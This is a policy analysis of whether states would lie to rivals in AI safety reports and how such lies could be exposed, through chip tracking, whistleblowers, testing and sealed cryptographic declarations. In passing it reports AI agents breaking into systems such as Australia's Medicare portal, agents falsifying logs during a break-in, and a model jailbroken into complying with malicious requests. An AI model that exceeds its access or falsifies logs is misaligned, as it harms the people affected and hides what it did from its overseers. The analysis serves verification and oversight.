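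Roberts found that governments had more ways of responding to violations by 2001 than Iklé had expected, including specialized treaty bodies and the UN Security Council. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, credited sanctions with helping to bring its leaders to an agreement. But countries that a violation didn't threaten showed little interest in punishing it. Middle Eastern governments cared little about North Korea's programme, and East Asian governments cared little about Iraq's. A false report about an AI model that could spread across the internet might alarm more countries than either programme did, but one about a model built to attack American networks might not.

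### Does a bad record follow a state?

Even without formal sanctions, exposure could hurt a state that lied if other states treated it differently afterwards. Theories of reputation assume they would, but political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether states judge each other by past behaviour.

The best-known sceptics worked from historical records of what leaders said and wrote. Ted Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about how the United States would act in Europe or East Asia from what it did in less important regions. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), which examines crises among the European powers before the First World War, argues that a state attributes a rival's behaviour to character when the rival stands firm, but to circumstances when the rival backs down, because it likes that result. A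 rival that backs down therefore doesn't get a reputation for weakness. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) found no sign that Nazi leaders in the 1930s or American policy-makers during the Cold War predicted what their opponents would do from whether those opponents had backed down before. Both groups looked at the opponents' military power and at what was at stake.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) argues that this method would miss the effects of reputation even if they existed. A rival's past behaviour shapes a government's view of what that rival cares about, but the government may no longer mention the source of that view once a crisis begins. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain wouldn't fight. A historian who read only the records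 from after the invasion would find no direct evidence of this reasoning.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore looked at which countries get challenged in the first place. Their data covered 2,332 militarized incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to fighting. A country acquired a bad record if it backed down in a dispute without using force, and they assumed the effect of this faded over ten years. After controlling for factors such as military strength, distance and the number of disputes the country had been involved in, they found that a country that had backed down the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not backed down in ten years.

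The effect was weaker, an increase of about 60%, among countries that had only watched the original dispute. It was far stronger when the new dispute was over the same subject as the old one. A country that had given way over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while giving way over something else had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect on such challenges. A change of leader made no detectable difference.

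These are correlations. A country may give way because it has recently become weaker in a way the data don't capture, and that weakness would invite new challenges whatever others thought of its record. The effect remained when each pair of countries was compared only with itself over time, but this rules out only lasting differences between pairs. A critic who replied in War on the Rocks granted that a state's past behaviour probably has some influence on potential adversaries, but rejected the common claim that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. The statistics don't support such a broad claim either, since the effect shrinks as the situations become less alike.

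All four works concern resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk war. Sartori's and Guisinger and Smith's theories concern honesty, which is what matters for a safety report. A state's resolve does not determine whether it tells the truth. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mention separate studies that have found reputations for honesty, and in War on the Rocks they point out that countries that keep their alliance commitments get better terms from later allies. A reputation for keeping commitments is closer to what a safety report requires, though a broken public promise is much easier to see than a faked test result.

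If a reputation for honesty works like a reputation for resolve, B would react to a lie more strongly than countries that only heard about it, and the lie would mostly damage the credibility of A's later reports about AI. Replacing A's leader might not restore that credibility, although China's recovery after SARS suggests that dismissing the officials responsible can help. Mercer's argument, extended to honesty, implies that exposure would also hurt A if A and B are rivals. B would attribute a lie to A's character but truthful reports to A's circumstances, so A could lose trust through one lie and gain almost none through years of honesty.

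### When the discoverer tells nobody

Optimists can reply that the four steps matter only for penalties imposed by others besides B. B can stop believing A without disclosing the lie or convincing anyone else of it. It can quietly restore the precaution it dropped, ignore A's next reassuring report and plan for the worst. The 10% figure then understates the deterrent, because B can respond this way as soon as it discovers the lie, and the chance of discovery is 50%.

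If A loses its gain only when all four steps are complete, a further penalty must be at least 8.5 times the gain to deter a lie. If B restores its precaution whenever it discovers a lie, in time to cancel the gain, the lie succeeds only half the time and a public penalty of 4.8 times the gain is enough. If A also loses as much from B privately disbelieving its later reports as it hoped to gain from the lie, A breaks even without any public penalty.

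The US response to distillation suggests that a government will act on beliefs that others don't share. Qian, an analyst quoted by the security managers' association ASIS International, said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

But silent hedging deters A only if A expects it. With the illustrative figures, if A told five lies, there would be a 24% chance that it heard no accusation, but only a 3% chance that B had discovered none of the lies. A might take the silence as proof that lying was safe and keep lying. B could correct that impression by hinting at what it knows, at some risk to its sources.

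B's private disbelief also does A little harm if B never trusted A. False alarms do more harm when B keeps its suspicions to itself, because A can't correct an error it never hears about. If an honest A suffers a false alarm 10% of the time, and each one hurts A as much as a successful lie would help it, even odds of discovery are no longer enough to make honesty as good for A as lying. The chance of discovery has to reach 55%.

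## How likely and how soon a false AI safety report would be exposed

No government has yet publicly caught another in a false AI safety report, so the even odds of discovery used above were only an assumption. The best evidence comes from related matters, such as where the world's AI chips are, how long organizations hide wrongdoing and how soon the public hears about accidents. It suggests that State B could learn a good deal about State A's computers but much less about its test results.

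### Large computers and small files

Data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Public information about where the chips are is much sparser, and the sites that researchers have catalogued hold only 15% of the total.

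A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. If a government actively hides its chips, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice. But the 10,000-chip detection threshold comes from a single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

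Estimates of a whole country's computing power are even less precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That 3-million gap is equivalent to 30 hidden sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much of a hidden physical activity becomes public. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, a little over three years after American export controls began. Epoch AI's median estimate of the true total is 660,000, which would mean about 45% had become public. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. A falsified test score may be easier to hide,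 because an official can alter it without moving heavy equipment across borders or finding buyers, as smugglers must.

A government could make a false report without a hidden computer. It could train a model in a data centre that B has photographed many times and lie only about the model's test results. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, and so does much of the research behind it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide.

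However, researchers write down their ideas and experiments, and spies can steal those records. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and researchers at leading laboratories. It concluded that neither data centres nor AI laboratories were secure enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Scher also thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

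If B stole the model itself, it could rerun the tests and would hardly need A's report. Theft may be the only way to test an unreleased model. Lohn (2026) told an American congressional commission in April that China could find out what Mythos can do only by stealing it. But B can't count on stealing the model, and a laboratory that holds a valuable model has a strong reason to improve its security.

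Public documents can supply some of the missing information. Researchers at the Emerging Technology Observatory analysed thousands of AI procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the military was buying models trained on American chips, as well as the chips themselves. The military has to tell suppliers what it wants to buy, but it has no similar reason to publish a failed safety test.

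### Who would talk, and to whom

Insiders can provide information that satellites can't. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, at least 27 of whom worked for the organization they reported. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven. Two cases lasted 26 and 38 years.

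If a secret has the same chance of being exposed each year, a median of three years before exposure implies a rate of about 21% a year, and a mean of seven years implies about 13%. Both rates are probably too high for a state's AI secrets, because the sample contains only cases in which somebody spoke up successfully, most of the cases are American, and famous ones are overrepresented.

At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Much of the delay in exposure may therefore come before someone willing to report the problem learns of it, and a government can lengthen that delay by telling fewer people. Half of the whistleblowers went first to someone inside the organization. If a government were lying to its rival, an internal report could alert those responsible for the lie before anyone else.

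Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to their own authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess safety risks at large AI developers when they report serious dangers to the company or to state or federal officials. American intelligence staff can take classified complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, which doesn't cover AI systems built purely for military or national security purposes. China's Cybersecurity Law requires officials to protect people who report threats to network security.

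None of these laws protects an employee who tells a rival government that her own government's report was false. In the United States, the Espionage Act makes it a crime to give defence secrets to a foreign government. China's criminal code punishes passing state secrets abroad with up to life in prison, or with death in the most serious cases. A whistleblower who obeys the law has to trust the government that made the false statement, or some independent part of it, such as a court or legislature. The United States has more of these independent bodies than China, so a false American report seems more likely to be exposed through lawful whistleblowing.

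A government that takes over AI development can also watch its staff more closely than most companies do. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that after Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorized people to approve decisions about sensitive data and monitored staff for unusual behaviour. During the Second World War, staff at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, lived on site, almost completely isolated. Soviet spies still got in, and the Soviet Union learned a great deal about the project before Hiroshima, although the public learned little. For State B, the rival's knowledge is what matters.

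AI may reduce the number of people who could talk. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading systems, but expects AI to do a large share of the research within several years. If AI systems replaced all but 30 of the 300 staff in the earlier example, the yearly chance that someone talks would fall from 10% to 1%.

### Accidents abroad and tests of released models

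The public can learn of an AI accident within months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the public heard about it in September. Intrusions in May involving Google's Gemini models also became public in September.

In both cases, companies disclosed what their own systems had done, and no government had lied about it. A government that had filed a false report would try to keep an incident secret for longer, though it would have less control if the victim was abroad. This kind of exposure also requires an accident. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a visible accident in a year, and investigators trace half of such accidents to the right model, accidents would expose 5% of false reports a year. Investigators might fail if, for example, AI agents falsify logs, as they did during the Hugging Face break-in.

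Outside testing can be just as fast, and it doesn't require something to go wrong first. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the newest of which, V3.1, had come out about six weeks earlier. It found that another of the models, R1-0528, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If China had reported that the safeguards were effective, the United States could have disputed that within months, using a test that other countries could repeat on the same public model files.

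But governments can withhold the models that worry their rivals most. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways China might handle its first model as capable as Mythos. It might release the model with little intervention, give it first to ministries and then to trusted companies, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries, with outsiders hearing only rumours. In that last case, B would depend on spies, insiders and accidents.

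### How long a secret project might last

The best-known published estimates concern how soon a secret project would become dangerous, not how long it would stay hidden. They come from Plan A, a scenario by a group of AI forecasters in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, the forecasters think the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips by checking customer records and spotting large sites. They think a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan puts the share at about 99% and says that a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. Both figures come from the same project,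 so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

Most of that protection comes from the inspections. Without such an agreement, researchers have located only 15% of chips from public sources, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, although their data covered only large sites. More importantly, under today's arrangements a country could develop a secret model on most of its chips, in ordinary data centres, rather than on just 1.5% of them, and withhold the results. The estimate of more than a decade therefore gives little reason to trust an unverified safety report.

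Any overall exposure rate is a guess. Suppose that in a given year intelligence would expose 5% of lies about a secret model, insiders another 5% and accidents 3%, each independently of the others. Together they would expose about 12%, in line with the historical rate for lies told without inspectors in the country. If AI replaced most of the staff and insiders exposed only 1%, the total would fall to about 9%. If insiders still exposed 5%, but the company released the model and outside testers had a 30% chance of disproving the report, the total would rise to about 39%. Releasing the model may therefore affect the chance of exposure more than B's spying does.

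### When exposure comes too late

Even a fairly high yearly rate of exposure may not help if B has to act soon. The table shows the chance that a lie comes out before a deadline, such as the day B must decide whether to keep a precaution.

| Time until the deadline | 5% a year | 12% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1 year | 5% | 12% | 30% |
| 2 years | 10% | 23% | 51% |
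| 5 years | 23% | 47% | 83% |

Even with a 30% chance of exposure each year, the cumulative chance takes five years to reach the 83% chance of early exposure that B needs if every unsafe developer lies. At 12% a year, the cumulative chance takes about ten months to reach 10%, which is enough to deter a lie when the loss is nine times the gain.

Five years is a long time in AI. METR's rough time-horizon estimates for leading OpenAI models rose from a range of 75 to 350 minutes in November 2025 to about 11 hours in June 2026. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. At that pace, the time horizon grows six- to eightfold in a year. If a test log came to light two years after officials wrote the report, the best models would by then be completing tasks 40 to 64 times as long.

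Late exposure can still affect how much B trusts A's next report, but only if the next report matters. A country might gain such a large lead in AI that its rival can no longer punish it. If the chance that some country gains such a lead is one in three each year, and a lie has a 12% yearly chance of exposure, exposure comes first only about 24% of the time. If the yearly chance of a decisive lead is 5%, exposure comes first 71% of the time. When exposure would lose a country twice what an undetected lie would gain it, the chance of exposure must be about 33% to deter lying. The threat of exposure would therefore deter the lie when the yearly chance of a decisive lead is 5%, but not when it is one in three.

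Exposure through a disaster can also come too late to be useful, because even if the disaster proves beyond doubt that a report was false, B has already suffered the harm. Fear of such exposure also deters little. A government that expected a disaster at home would have its own reasons to prevent it, and one that expected no disaster wouldn't expect to be exposed by one.

A good counterargument is that A can't know that it will win the race or that its lie will last until then. Some historical lies came out within weeks. High stakes also increase the penalty for being caught. If B discovered halfway through a close race that A had hidden a dangerous model, B might cut off A's chip supply or sabotage its data centres. And if no country gets a decisive lead, A will have to deal with B for decades. Long after the model in the false report is obsolete, A may need B to believe, for instance, that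 an escaped agent was an accident.

The deterrent effect of later exposure on A depends mostly on how long its leaders expect the rivalry to last. They have little reason to fear a leak in year four if they believe AI will settle the rivalry within two years, and much more if they expect a long competition like the one over nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing are planning further talks, which suggests that they expect to keep dealing with each other. But a government that expected to win soon would also have reasons to attend, so B can't infer much from A's attendance.

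### Making exposure more likely

The checks that could be set up soonest rely on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with AI rules. Three use devices in or around AI chips, and most of these still need a lot of development. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, which governments could start with little preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as feasible in under a year. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well such methods work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator has, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

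Exposure would be more likely if it were safer to talk. Employers retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, and four received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting and visas for foreign whistleblowers, and Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to the whistleblower's family too. For someone in a secret state laboratory, protecting the family may be the hardest part, because a government can hold relatives responsible after the employee has left. If such guarantees raised each person's yearly chance of talking from one in 3,000 to one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 300 staff would talk in a given year would rise from 10% to 26%. With 30 staff, it would reach only 3%.

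Financial rewards for whistleblowers are harder to adapt to reports between governments. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their tips bring in, and by Scher's account it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A false report between governments produces no fine to share. B could pay informants itself, but A would say they had been bribed, and third countries might agree. Payments might also attract people with invented stories, and false accusations weaken deterrence. A fund run by neutral countries would avoid some of these problems if it paid informants only after checking their tips.

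A government project could also give whistleblowers a way to raise concerns internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes regular reports to senior officials, protected channels for urgent warnings and a formal procedure for dissent. These would help most with honest mistakes, where the laboratory knows of a problem and the ministry doesn't. They would help much less if the ministry had ordered the false report.

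The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher proposes similar interviews with researchers who could work on forbidden projects, possibly overseen by the researcher's own government to prevent misconduct. A researcher is unlikely to contradict her government with one of its officials in the room. Private interviews with randomly chosen staff would be more revealing, but a government would worry about what else its staff might disclose.

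A could also have several employees sign each report. Scher suggests statements from at least five people in different divisions, modelled on the American law that makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts. He thinks a highly competent violator would get round this easily. Still, five people would know what the report claimed, and A couldn't later blame a false report on one careless official.

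These witnesses are more useful if the evidence survives. A government could agree to keep the original test logs and a copy of each tested model for, say, ten years, so that investigators could rerun the test on the same model instead of relying on people's memories. The government would also have to keep the original prompts, settings and scoring rules, because a later test that used better methods and found a danger the original missed wouldn't prove that the report was a lie.

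### A sealed declaration, step by step

The government that keeps the logs can still edit them, and it won't want to show them while the model is new. A sealed declaration addresses both problems. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed one for arms control in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), with North Korea's nuclear programme as their example. Scher suggests something similar for AI, a signed ledger of a laboratory's code that inspectors could audit later.

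For an AI safety test it might work as follows.

1. State A puts together a file with the full test log, the prompts, the scoring rules, the version of the model and the names of the people responsible.
2. It adds a long random number to the file. Otherwise B might guess the contents of a short or standard form by trying all the likely versions.
3. A runs the file through a public formula called a hash function, such as SHA-256. This produces a digital fingerprint, a string of 64 letters and digits. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file or to make a second file that matches it.
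4. A gives B the fingerprint along with its safety report. B learns nothing about the test from it, but both governments record the date.
5. Two years later, or after an incident, A hands over the file and the random number.
6. B runs them through the same formula. If the result matches the old fingerprint, B knows that the file existed on the recorded date and that nobody has changed it since.

A match doesn't show whether the file was true. A could invent a test log, seal it and open it two years later, and the fingerprint would still match. A could also run a test 20 times and seal only the best result. Or it could send B two fingerprints, one for a log showing a pass and one for a log showing a failure, and later open whichever log it preferred. The two governments could prevent this last trick by allowing only one numbered seal for each test of each model.

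Sealing makes lying harder because A has to settle on the details of its story before it knows what will leak. If a defector later reveals the real log, A can't quietly rewrite its own copy to match. It also can't easily claim that an honest clerk made a mistake, since the sealed file lists the people who ran the test and their results. Suppose a lie risks nine times its gain. If sealing cut the share of exposed lies that pass as honest mistakes from half to one in ten, the chance of exposure needed to deter that lie would fall from 18% to about 11%.

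A might refuse to open the file. B should then assume the worst, as buyers do when a seller who could prove a product's quality stays silent. The fingerprint strengthens this inference because A can't deny having claimed to hold a record. A might still have a reasonable excuse, for example that the old log describes a weakness its newer models share. Splitting the file into parts with separate fingerprints would let A open the test scores and keep the description of the weakness sealed.

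The governments could also use sealed files for random audits. Suppose A seals 20 test records a year and lets B choose four at random to open two years later. Each record then has a 20% chance of being opened. If B can recognize half of the invented logs it opens, a false record has a 10% chance of exposure even without a spy, insider or accident. To recognize an invented log, B would need something to compare it with, such as a preserved copy of the model on which a neutral laboratory could rerun the test. The sealed file would also have to contain the model's fingerprint, because otherwise A could supply a safer model for the rerun.
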